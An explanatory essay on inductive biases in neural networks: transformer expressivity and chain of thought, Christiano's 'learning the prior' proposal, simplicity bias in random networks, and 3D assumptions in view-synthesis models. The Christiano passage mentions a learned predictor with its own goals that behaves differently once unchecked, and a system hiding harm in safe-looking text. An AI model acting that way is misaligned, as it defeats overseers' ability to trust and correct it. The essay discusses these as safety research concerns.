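"Limited precision" means that each number in the transformer has at most some fixed multiple of log n bits, where n is the input's length in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, just enough to give every position its own number. Without such a limit, a transformer could pack its whole input into a single number, and earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything relied on infinite precision. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, showed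 that the bound still holds at precisions far higher than is practical. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of these theorems, reports that if the number of bits stays constant as inputs grow, the transformer is limited to a smaller class of problems, which excludes telling whether most of its input bits are 1.

### Five cups and a long series of swaps

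A ball is under the last of five cups in a row. Somebody swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The ball stays at position 5 after the first swap, moves to 3 on the second and stays there on the third. Tracking the ball this way takes one step per swap, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps, one after another.

A faster method works out the combined effect of each neighbouring pair of swaps, all at the same time, then combines those results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds keeps growing, though slowly, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers would eventually have too few.

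It could still succeed if a better shortcut existed. One exists for two cups, because the ball has changed places exactly when the number of swaps is odd, and threshold gates can count. More elaborate shortcuts exist for three and four cups, but nobody knows one for five. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain why using a 1989 theorem by David Barrington. Tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to log n. A fixed-depth shortcut for five cups would therefore give one for every problem in NC¹.

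Most researchers believe that no such shortcut exists (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. We therefore know that a single pass stays within TC⁰, but can only conjecture that tracking five cups lies outside it. The result also concerns only perfect answers on sufficiently long inputs, so it doesn't settle what a given transformer can do with 20 swaps.

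He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, extend the argument to average accuracy and test how long a sequence small transformers can track. The models read a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and had to name the combined result. Each rearrangement was one of the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right one time in 60. He and colleagues conclude that no fixed-depth circuit can do much better than that on long enough sequences. This conclusion must also rest on an unproved assumption, since an unconditional proof would settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Two-layer models tracked about the first 8 rearrangements, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. The models had received the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain why they stopped there.

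Models can fail at these tasks for reasons other than the limit the theorem proves. He and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on sequences of only four rearrangements. It got 62 per cent right when it could write out its reasoning and at most 3 per cent when it couldn't. But a network with dozens of layers has more than enough depth for four items. Without written reasoning, the Qwen3 models also did just as badly on two other sets of 60 operations for which fixed-depth shortcuts exist. Training had evidently not taught them a method their architecture allows.

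*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) has the same problem. It proves that tracking five or more identical objects through a video is as hard as the written version, and gives this as a reason why models that process video need intermediate steps. But the models it tested in early 2026 performed at about chance with three cups and five swaps, and no better with two cups, where counting the swaps is enough. Gemini-3-Pro wrote out the moves but listed swaps that never happened. These models failed to detect the motion, and that failure is unrelated to TC⁰.

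### How written steps lift the limit

Language models usually write intermediate text, called chain of thought, before they answer, and each token they write becomes part of the input to the next pass. In the cup game, a model can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each pass only has to look up the last position and the next swap. When He and colleagues trained their small transformers to do this, the models were right every time on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements. Replacing the written steps with filler cut their accuracy to chance level, between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent.

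Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved a general version by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape, the transformer adds up all the past moves to work out where the machine is, then looks up what it wrote when it was last there. The transformer can do all of this in a single pass, so imitating t steps of the machine takes t tokens.

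What a transformer gains depends on how fast the number of written steps grows with the input:

| Written steps for an input of length n | Example for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Still at most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including five cups |
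| Any power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last row covers nearly everything computer scientists consider feasible to compute, although a million passes through a large model would be very expensive. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that ordinary attention can imitate any Turing machine, given unlimited steps.

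The extra steps have to carry results forward. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that blank tokens, which give a model more positions to compute with, let it solve every problem in TC⁰ but none outside it, because all the computation still happens in one pass. The model doesn't have to write the results down, however. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that a transformer can track a system with a fixed number of states by running the same block of layers a number of times proportional to log n. This matches the 20 rounds of pairing for a million swaps.

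Even when an architecture allows a model to use written steps, the training data can determine whether it learns to. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a one-layer transformer that has to follow a chain of links to its end and gets a reward only for the right final answer. They prove that if enough training examples start near the end of the chain, the model learns to follow it link by link and then handles longer chains than it trained on. Without those easy examples, even exponentially long training leaves its behaviour almost unchanged.

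A bound on a component therefore need not bound the system that uses it. The theorem about a single pass holds for every pass a reasoning model makes, but the model can do far more over many passes because it stores results and runs again. Lin's argument about feedforward networks has the same gap, since a program can supply the memory such a network lacks by calling it repeatedly and saving its outputs. Even a complete effective theory of transformers would have to cover this loop to bound the systems people use.

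The bound still applies where designers allow only one pass, as in He and colleagues' example of a model that grades another model's reasoning. The grader can check a step that follows from earlier ones by a short computation, but it can't fill in a long calculation that the reasoning skips.

Designers introduced this limit unintentionally when they gave transformers a fixed depth so that they could process all positions at once, which makes training fast. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. Merrill and colleagues found that this holds for common state-space models, which carry a running summary along the sequence and look better suited to tracking cups. Letting each input change how the summary updates removed the limit, and a single layer then learned the task.

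### Supplying a prior on purpose

Designers can also add assumptions deliberately, to make a system generalise as people would want. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for this in *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020). A prior is the weight that a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees any data. Christiano worried that neural networks start with the wrong prior, and that a network flexible enough to overcome this may do so by learning a better prior of its own.

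He illustrated this with a programming language in which one has to write every character ten times. A program of 1,000 characters then takes 10,000. An interpreter for a normal language might take 300 characters, or 3,000 after the repetition. Writing the interpreter and then the original program would take 4,000 in total, so a learner that prefers short programs will choose this indirect route. In the same way, Christiano argued, the simplest good predictor of the world may be a program that does its own reasoning and has its own goals. It might predict well only while that serves those goals, and do something else once nobody can check its predictions. He wanted to give the system a prior good enough that no such program could beat it.

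*Learning the prior* (2020) proposes a way to do this. A standard illustration has a set of labelled dog photographs, D, in which every husky stands on snow, and a second set, D*, in which some stand on grass. An ordinary network might learn that a white lower half means a husky. People would know better, but they can't read through a huge dataset to learn from it themselves. Christiano's procedure splits the work:

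1. A computer proposes a text, Z, of background claims, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf".
2. People judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, which gives Prior(Z).
3. People take Z as true and predict the labels of some photographs from both D and D*. A network, f, learns to imitate these predictions.
4. The computer looks for the text Z* that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over the photographs x in D and their labels y. Steps 3 and 4 run in parallel, because people have to make predictions from each new version of the text.
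5. The network f uses Z* to label the rest of D*.

The snow rule and the wolf description fit D equally well, so the choice between them depends on Prior(Z). This is a soft bias, so enough photographs that favoured the snow rule would overturn it. The network also doesn't need to extrapolate from snow to grass, because its training includes examples of people applying Z to photographs from D*.

The procedure costs more than ordinary training because it needs human predictions for each new text. It may also perform worse. Christiano insisted that a safe system has to be competitive, because people will tend to abandon a weaker system for a stronger one. Yet f imitates people who are using Z, so it could not learn a pattern that nobody could put into words or apply, however much data supported it. This would be a human-supplied limit in the strictest sense. Christiano hoped to raise the limit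 by giving the people AI assistance, so that they could work with texts far too long for anyone to read.

Replies to the proposal mostly questioned whether its parts would work. One commenter did not know how to assign a prior to a large collection of claims about the world, since the claims may interact in complicated ways. People might be able to judge whether a small change makes the whole collection more or less plausible, which would be enough for the search. Another doubted that Z and f would stay separate, because f predicts better if it also learns facts about the world, and people would not assess those facts when they judged Z. A third feared that a capable system could hide something harmful in a text that looked safe. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later analysis, describes the idea as instructive but not a complete plan, and identifies what form Z should take as the central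 unsolved issue.

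## What untrained networks already favour

Christiano wanted to replace the prior that neural networks start with. Networks have this prior because many more settings of the weights produce some functions than others. Researchers have tried to measure it by estimating how much inductive bias a task needs and by drawing weights at random to see which functions appear.

### Bias in bits

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, start from a hypothesis space, meaning a broad set of candidate models, and a fixed training set. The bias a task needs is the information required to pick out the models that generalise from those that merely fit the data:

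I = −log₂ P(test error ≤ ε | the model fits the training data)

If 1 in 1,024 of the models that fit also generalises, the task needs 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. In the oatmeal example, four labellings fit the six known bowls and one of them labels the other two bowls correctly, so the task needs 2 bits. If one mistake is acceptable, three of the four labellings qualify and the task needs only about 0.4 bits.

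For real tasks, Boopathy and colleagues used a hypothesis space containing every function that varies no faster than a set limit. The size of this space grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the inputs vary, which they put at 14 for MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and 27 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Each training example removes as many dimensions from the space as the model has outputs. With ten outputs, MNIST's 60,000 training images remove 600,000 dimensions, which barely reduces a requirement of about 10¹⁶ bits.

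That figure was an upper bound. A year later, *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) estimated the quantity directly for two other spaces, one of smooth functions that fit the training data and one of plain fully connected networks after training.

| Task | Upper bound in bits (2023) | Smooth functions (2024) | Trained plain networks (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
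| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1 |
| MNIST | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327 |
| Omniglot (recognising a handwritten character from one example) | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,926 |

The pendulum task differs somewhat between the two years, and the Omniglot test had 20 characters to choose from in 2023 and five in 2024, but these differences can't explain a gap of more than 140 orders of magnitude. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the earlier figures being upper bounds, whereas theirs are more precise estimates. They add that their spaces, though broad, may also be more restricted. The number of bits measures how far the set of candidates has to shrink, not how much anybody had to know. The one-line rule that allows only even functions, for example, removes about half the dimensions of an enormous space. A figure of 10¹⁶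 bits for digits therefore doesn't mean that people supplied that much knowledge about them, and the 2023 figures are far larger than any practical model.

The 2024 figures have a different weakness, which is that they are extrapolated. An event that needs 38 bits happens about once in 275 billion draws, too rarely to observe, so the team measured the test errors of a sample of models, fitted a curve to them and used the curve's tail to estimate the probability of a very low error. For the last column the sample was 100 networks, enough to observe directly only events of up to about 7 bits. The 327 bits for CIFAR-10 therefore depend entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

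Those 100 networks had also been trained with gradient descent, so the drop from 2,568 bits to 38 on MNIST is due to both the architecture and the training. Separating their effects requires finding untrained networks that fit the data.

### Drawing the weights at random

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) first studied a network without any training data. The network took seven inputs and gave one output, each either 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

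Some functions came up many times in the ten billion draws, whereas if every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The counts closely followed the rule that the rth most common function has a probability of 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which is about one draw in 89 for the most common function and one in 890 for the tenth. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs.

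Roughly speaking, simple functions leave most of the weights free to vary. For example, a network outputs 0 for every input if its final weights are negative enough, almost regardless of its other weights. But it needs a precise arrangement of many weights to report whether an odd number of inputs are 1, because its output has to flip whenever any single input flips.

This showed that random networks tend to compute simple functions, but not that this tendency is why trained networks generalise. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened the tendency in networks with an S-shaped activation function (tanh). They did this by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which makes complex functions more common. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the wider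 range of starting weights did much worse on simple target functions. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

Even the weakened networks gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this didn't offset the far greater number of complex functions. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so a network that gives each a probability proportional to 2^(−K) is about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. If the probability fell only half as steeply, as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 would appear a trillion times as often as functions of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues' published version (2025) describes ordinary networks' preference for simplicity as exactly cancelling the growth in the number of functions. This preference resembles the weighting in Solomonoff induction, though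 it is unclear whether the resemblance is more than superficial.

The experiment has a confound because the range of the starting weights also affects how gradient descent proceeds. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this by multiplying the preference measured in random networks by how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The result closely matched the complexities that trained networks reached. So for a seven-input problem, training mostly selects what random drawing would have selected. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they saw the same decline with wider starting weights but couldn't repeat the calculation.

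### What gradient descent adds

A more direct test draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits the training data, then checks it on new cases. Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this "guess and check" and reported that it generalised about as well as gradient descent. The method is far too slow for anything large. Coin tosses would match 16 two-way labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion.

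Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. The task was for LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart after seeing 16 examples. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, gradient descent got 83.6 per cent of new digits right and random drawing got 82.8. But those weights were so large that the loss was close to zero as soon as the network classified every example correctly, so training practically stopped there. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of random drawing didn't change, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change which digit it picks.

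Guessing would score 50 per cent, so random drawing delivers about 70 per cent of the improvement over guessing. Gradient descent then removes almost four fifths of the remaining errors, reducing them from 17 in 100 to 4. Whether one calls that a secondary effect depends on what one is trying to explain. The architecture is the first place to look for why networks generalise at all, but the further reduction in errors would matter to an engineer choosing a system.

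Peleg and Hein also varied the network's width and depth. Making it wider improved the results of gradient descent but barely changed those of random drawing, so they credit the benefit of width to gradient descent. Adding layers never helped gradient descent and made random drawing worse, which they attribute to the architecture, at least with so few examples. They don't claim that depth hurts when data are plentiful.

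In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved a sharper version for the simplified problem of filling in a table of numbers from partial measurements. Suppose every entry is a row number times a column number. If the top row of a two-by-two table is 2 and 4 and the bottom row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6. The model is a product of weight matrices. As the matrices get wider, a random product increasingly resembles a table of unrelated numbers, and drawing random weights until they fit the known entries ends up giving no information about the others. Gradient descent still finds the pattern, and the paper proves this for the simplest two-layer case. With many layers, a random product almost always has the row-times-column form already, so drawing random weights succeeds too. The theorem for many layers requires a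 linear network, a target of exactly this form and rescaled weights, so it doesn't contradict what Peleg and Hein saw in real networks.

The two sides disagree about whether the preference comes from the architecture or the training procedure. Humans supply both, so on either view the network did not learn the preference from data.

### "Deep lifts"

In October 2026 Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a guarantee for random drawing in deep networks of rectified linear units with continuous weights. Earlier proofs had mostly needed weights restricted to a fixed list of values, or shallow networks. Their learner picks uniformly among all weight settings, within set limits, that fit n training examples to a chosen tolerance. The labels have to be exact. The main assumption is that some smaller network, w units wide and d layers deep, matches the true function to within half the tolerance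 on every input that can occur. The large network, W wide and D deep, must be wider than the small one and at least as deep. Then, with high probability, the share of new cases on which the learner misses by more than the tolerance is at most about

wdWD / n

leaving out logarithms and a constant. If W is 1,000, D is 10, w is 10 and d is 3, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights.

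The proof counts copies of the small network inside the large one. In each layer, ten units compute what the small network computes, and strongly negative constants switch the other 990 off. A unit that is off outputs zero, so the weights leading out of it can take any value. Of the million weights between two layers, 990,000 are therefore free and only 10,000 have to stay near particular values, so the copies fill a substantial volume of the space of weights. A network that is wrong on a share t of cases fits n random examples with a probability of at most about e^(−tn). With enough examples, the copies take up more volume than all the inaccurate networks that still fit the examples by chance.

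The theorem explains why surplus weights need not ruin generalisation, but it does not come close to guaranteeing anything about ordinary systems. In the example above, MNIST's 60,000 images would be too few even before multiplying by the constant, which grows with the number of pixels. The guarantee also weakens as the network widens, because W is in the numerator, so it is compatible with Alexander and colleagues' result. Madhow and Wang extend the theorem to wrong labels, but if a fixed share of labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly W times that share. At a width of 1,000, one wrong label in 1,000 is enough to make the bound uninformative. They also acknowledge that nobody could run their learner in practice.

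Random drawing does well here because a small network describes the truth. That is an assumption about the world, and the architecture cannot make it true.

### Restoring a picture without a training set

In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2018) showed vividly that an architecture favours some images over others. They fed a fixed pattern of noise to a convolutional network with random weights, then adjusted the weights until the output resembled a damaged photograph, using no other pictures. If they stopped early enough, the output was a cleaner version of the photograph, because the network reproduced the scene long before it reproduced the speckles. To fill holes, they measured the error only on the intact pixels.

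If the fitting continues, the network copies the speckles as well, so this preference is a soft bias and the stopping time is part of the method. The network is called "untrained" because it uses no training set, but gradient descent still fits it to the one picture.

Later work narrowed down the cause. *Deep Decoder* (Heckel and Hand, 2018) reported comparable results from a much smaller network without learned convolutions. The network repeatedly enlarged a coarse grid and mixed its channels at each pixel. It had too few weights to copy the noise well, so it didn't depend on early stopping. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi then proved, for a simplified network, that the fixed smoothing from enlarging the grid makes gradient descent fit smooth parts of a picture first. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (Cheng and colleagues, 2019) showed that the untrained network becomes a standard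 statistical model when it has very many channels. In that model, the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position.

That modest knowledge of pictures is enough to remove speckles or continue a brick wall across a scratch, since nearby pixels in photographs tend to be alike. It includes nothing about eyes, and Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect the method to fill a large hole in a face. In some image generators, locality and equivariance predict whole new pictures, but those models also have a training set.

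### How far a general preference goes

Designers chose convolution because they knew something about images. People also supplied the preference for simple functions, but for the most part they didn't choose it as an assumption about the world. Engineers settled on the standard range for starting weights largely to stop signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers, and Mingard and colleagues' experiment suggests that a wider range would have removed much of this preference. Researchers measured the preference only after the networks were already working.

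The preference for simple functions gives a network little information about any particular subject. On the seven-input problem, the networks with the strongest preference did as badly as the others when the target was very complex. The preference doesn't limit what the network can eventually learn, since the network can express nearly every function, but it can learn a target with no pattern only by training on all 128 inputs.

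The same limit seems to apply to Omniglot, a more realistic task. Moving from smooth functions to trained plain networks reduces the estimated number of bits needed by nearly 99 per cent for MNIST, but by only a third for Omniglot. In the Omniglot task, the network receives five labelled examples and a new character as one long list of pixels, and must identify which example the new character matches. A preference for simple functions does not favour comparing the new character with the examples. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues estimate that methods designed to learn from single examples, which have this comparison built in, provide between 1,400 and 2,500 bits.

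## Removing three-dimensional assumptions from models that predict unseen views

A general preference for simple functions includes nothing about rooms or cameras, so a network that predicts how a room looks from a new position must get its geometry from another source. For years, designers built that geometry into the best systems. Researchers have since removed it in stages, first the explicit model of the scene and then the camera labels, and measured how the predicted images changed.

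### How a radiance field draws a view

In 2020 Mildenhall and colleagues introduced the neural radiance field, or NeRF, a network that describes a single scene. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction. Its output is a colour and a density, which measures how strongly that point blocks light. To colour a pixel, a program follows the pixel's line of sight into the scene, queries the network at a series of points and combines the answers:

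C = Σᵢ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ, where αᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ) and Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ and σᵢ are the colour and density at point i, and δᵢ is the distance to the next point. The stretch between the two points blocks a share αᵢ of the light that reaches it, and Tᵢ is the share that gets past everything in front of it. Suppose a line of sight passes through thin haze (α = 0.1) and the blurred edge of a chair (0.8) before it hits a wall (1). The haze contributes 0.1 of the pixel's colour, the chair 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the wall 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Training adjusts the network until pixels computed this way match the photographs.

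NeRF's density depends only on the point, not on the camera, so a chair dense enough to hide the wall from one camera also hides whatever is behind it from every other camera. Objects look smaller with distance because lines of sight spread out from the lens. Training can't change any of this, so it is a hard bias, and it accounts for most of the agreement between NeRF's views. Colour, however, can vary with viewing direction. This lets a highlight move across a polished table as the camera moves, but it also lets NeRF reproduce a few photographs using a wrong shape whose colours change with the viewpoint. The formula guarantees that all views show the same shape, but whether that shape is correct depends on the photographs.

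NeRF therefore tends to need dozens of photographs of each scene. Later systems use a network trained on thousands of scenes to predict a three-dimensional description of a new scene from two or three photographs. Many describe the scene as a cloud of blurred, partly transparent blobs, called 3D Gaussians, and blend them from front to back in much the same way as NeRF.

### Networks without a model of the scene

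The Generative Query Network (GQN), which Eslami and Rezende described in 2018, had no built-in three-dimensional description of the scene. One network turned each picture and its camera position into a list of numbers, and the program added these lists together. A second network used the sum to draw the view from any requested position. Nothing in the design tied the numbers to places in space. But GQN worked on small pictures of simple computer-generated rooms, and a simulator supplied the exact camera positions.

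LVSM, by Jin and colleagues, does something similar with real photographs. Each eight-by-eight-pixel patch of an input photograph has 192 colour values and 384 numbers describing its lines of sight, and one layer of weights turns all 576 into a single token. The requested view has no colours yet, so its tokens come from the line-of-sight numbers alone. Two input photographs and one requested view, each 256 by 256 pixels, make 3,072 tokens. These pass through 24 transformer layers, and a final layer turns each token of the requested view into 192 colour values.

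The six numbers for each pixel are Plücker coordinates. For a camera at point o and a line of sight in direction d, they consist of d and the cross product o × d. Moving the camera along the line to o + td doesn't change them, because d × d is zero. The numbers therefore identify the line and its direction, but not the camera's position along it.

LVSM's designers still supply a good deal of geometry. The model needs the camera's position, orientation and focal length for every input photograph and for the view it draws, and a fixed formula converts these into lines of sight. The training clips also show only static scenes. The design leaves out depth, surfaces and the rule that near things hide far ones. The model generates each new view separately, so the design doesn't force two new views of a room to agree. Jin and colleagues found that LVSM can often draw a convincing new view from a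 single photograph. With no second photograph to compare, the model must have learned some cues to depth.

### Scores as the training data grow

Researchers usually score a predicted picture by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and MSE is the mean squared error,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

A PSNR of 20 dB means a typical error of 0.1 per pixel, and 30 dB means about 0.03. Each extra 3 dB halves the squared error, and 1 dB removes about a fifth of it. A slight shift greatly lowers a sharp picture's PSNR, so papers also report two other scores. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and higher is better. LPIPS compares the activity that two pictures produce inside a trained image network, and lower is better.

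Wang and colleagues trained four models on increasingly large subsets of RealEstate10K, a collection of video clips of homes and their surroundings, and tested them on the same 7,286 scenes. MVSplat and NoPoSplat represent the scene with 3D Gaussians, while LVSM and PT-LVSM do not represent it explicitly. MVSplat and LVSM receive the camera poses (positions and orientations) of the input photographs, but NoPoSplat and PT-LVSM (Wang and colleagues' adaptation of LVSM) do not. The table gives PSNR.

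| Model | Explicit 3D scene | Input poses given | 1,202 scenes | 4,121 | 16,449 | 66,033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVSplat | Yes | Yes | 25.24 | 26.06 | 26.38 | 26.45 |
| LVSM | No | Yes | 25.67 | 26.52 | 27.11 | 27.60 |
| NoPoSplat | Yes | No | 25.09 | 25.33 | 25.43 | 25.46 |
| PT-LVSM | No | No | 20.80 | 22.92 | 24.54 | 26.00 |

The last fourfold increase in data reduced squared error by less than 2 per cent for MVSplat and NoPoSplat, about 11 per cent for LVSM and 29 per cent for PT-LVSM. Wang and colleagues sum up the pattern as "the less you depend, the more you learn".

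The curves for the pair without input poses cross, as they do for a false symmetry in a noisy regression. NoPoSplat leads by 4.3 dB in PSNR with 1,202 scenes and trails by 0.5 dB with 66,033, although it still leads on SSIM (0.854 against 0.825). For the pair with poses, whether the curves cross depends on the metric. On PSNR, LVSM leads at every data size, so built-in structure never gives an advantage. On SSIM, MVSplat leads 0.849 to 0.831 with the least data, and the two tie at 0.874 with the most. On LPIPS, MVSplat also leads at first, but LVSM matches it at 16,449 scenes and does better with more.

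3D Gaussians alone can't explain the apparent ceiling in MVSplat's flat curve. GS-LRM, a large transformer that also outputs Gaussians, scored 28.10 dB on the same collection in Jin and colleagues' comparison, while MVSplat scored 26.39. The plateau is a result of MVSplat's whole design, including its size and how it matches photographs. GS-LRM is a better comparison for LVSM because both are 24-layer transformers trained on 64 processors. LVSM scored 29.67 dB, a lead of 1.6 dB. On two collections of scanned or modelled objects, its lead was 1.8 and 3.0 dB, and Jin and colleagues attribute the larger lead to materials that hand-designed 3D representations handle badly. This is better evidence of a limit than the flat curve, because a limiting assumption should hurt performance most where it fits worst.

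Most of these tests use views that lie between the input cameras. When Wang and colleagues tested views beyond them, every model got worse, but PT-LVSM dropped to 19.18 and NoPoSplat only to 22.42. PT-LVSM, which has no explicit 3D scene, had outscored NoPoSplat only on the easier views between the cameras. When models were given the input poses, the one without an explicit 3D scene did better, with LVSM scoring 23.80 and MVSplat 20.00. Removing the explicit scene therefore doesn't have a consistent effect on views far from the inputs.

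### Matching the computation

Wang and colleagues gave each model the same scenes but kept its official training settings, so the amount of computation differed. An experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that this difference doesn't explain LVSM's lead over MVSplat. They trained a small LVSM on a single processor for seven days, and it scored 27.66 dB, about 1.3 dB above MVSplat, the best earlier model trained on one processor.

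Unequal computation did distort a different comparison, between two versions of LVSM that Jin and colleagues built. The decoder-only version passes the input photographs through the whole network again for every new view. The encoder-decoder version first condenses them into a fixed number of tokens, then draws every view from those tokens. It scored 28.58, against 29.67 for the decoder-only version. Jin and colleagues concluded that an intermediate description of the scene is itself a limiting assumption.

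Kim and colleagues revisited the question by counting arithmetic operations. Most of the computation in these models is proportional to the number of images that pass through the network. To draw T views of a scene from C photographs, a decoder-only model processes T × (C + 1) images, because it processes the photographs again for each view. Kim and colleagues' encoder-decoder model, SVSM, processes C + T. With two photographs and six new views, the decoder-only model processes 18 images and SVSM processes 8. If both models have the same number of weights and training steps, the decoder-only model therefore uses more than twice as much computation, and it performs better in that comparison.

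Across a range of model sizes, SVSM matched the quality of decoder-only LVSM with about a third of the operations. As computation grew, the two improved at the same rate. Kim and colleagues' best model scored 30.01 after 0.77 × 10²¹ operations, while LVSM needed 1.60 × 10²¹ to score 29.67.

Jin and colleagues' encoder-decoder used 2.53 × 10²¹ operations by Kim and colleagues' count, so a shortage of computation doesn't explain its weakness. The cause was its fixed number of tokens. SVSM keeps all the tokens from the input photographs, and when Kim and colleagues gave it a fixed number instead, it too improved much more slowly. The harm therefore comes from squeezing the scene into a fixed-size description, rather than from using a shared description.

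Comparing models at equal computation also favors some designs over others. SVSM needs more training examples than LVSM, which did better when examples were limited. Sun, Choe and colleagues instead compared models that use equal computation to draw a view, and report that a decoder-only design beat encoder-decoder designs while using fewer weights. Their design stores the results of processing the input photographs and reuses them for each new view, so it avoids the repeated processing that made LVSM computationally intensive.

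Neither SVSM nor LVSM has an explicit 3D scene, but Kim and colleagues found a case where building in more geometry helped. With four input photographs instead of two, SVSM soon stopped improving as computation grew. They then made each of its attention layers use the cameras' relative positions to bring tokens into a common frame of reference. With this change, SVSM improved again as computation grew and scored 26.87, against 26.19 for an LVSM with the same change and nearly equal computation.

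### Removing the camera labels

LVSM can inherit mistakes in its camera labels. UP-LVSM (Wang and colleagues) and *RayZer* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) do without these labels and infer the camera pose instead. During training, one part of the network takes in the target picture and outputs a short description of a camera. Another part redraws the target from that description and the remaining photographs. If the redrawn picture is wrong, training adjusts both parts.

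Without any labels, RayZer outscored an LVSM of comparable size on two collections of real video, by 24.36 to 23.69 and by 27.48 to 27.00. On RealEstate10K, UP-LVSM scored 28.82, against 27.60 for the LVSM that Wang and colleagues retrained. Jin and colleagues' original LVSM, which used smaller patches and slightly larger images, scored 29.67, so UP-LVSM beat a weaker version of the model.

The order reverses on Objaverse, a collection of computer-made objects whose exact camera poses are available. LVSM beats RayZer by 32.34 to 31.52 in Jiang and colleagues' test, and it beats UP-LVSM by 30.22 to 26.12 in Wang and colleagues'. UP-LVSM barely improved, from 26.02 to 26.12, when the number of objects rose from 32,000 to 128,000, so dropping the labels did not guarantee continued gains. Both teams take the reversal as a sign that errors in the software's poses hold LVSM back on real video.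 Wang and colleagues also added random errors to the training poses, and even the smallest amount clearly hurt LVSM. This shows that LVSM is sensitive to such errors, but it doesn't measure how large the errors in the real labels are.

There is a rival explanation. At test time, LVSM receives the pose of the requested view from a label, while UP-LVSM and RayZer infer it from the very picture they have to predict. UP-LVSM's description of the camera has only seven numbers, and the picture has 150,528 colour values, so it can't carry much of the picture. It could still carry a correction that suits this particular target. (Models such as NoPoSplat get similar help, because testers adjust the requested pose until the output lines up with the true picture.)

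Wang and colleagues also tested UP-LVSM without letting it see the target view. They used 1,202 labelled scenes to fit a linear formula from ordinary camera poses to UP-LVSM's seven numbers, and fine-tuned the model along with it. When UP-LVSM drew each view from a labelled pose, its score dropped only from 28.82 to 28.41, so seeing the target seems to explain about 0.4 dB of its 1.2 dB lead over the retrained LVSM. UP-LVSM also starts from DINOv2, a network that had already learned general image features from unlabelled pictures. Those features can't explain the rest of the lead by themselves, because PT-LVSM starts from DINOv2 too and scored only 26.00.

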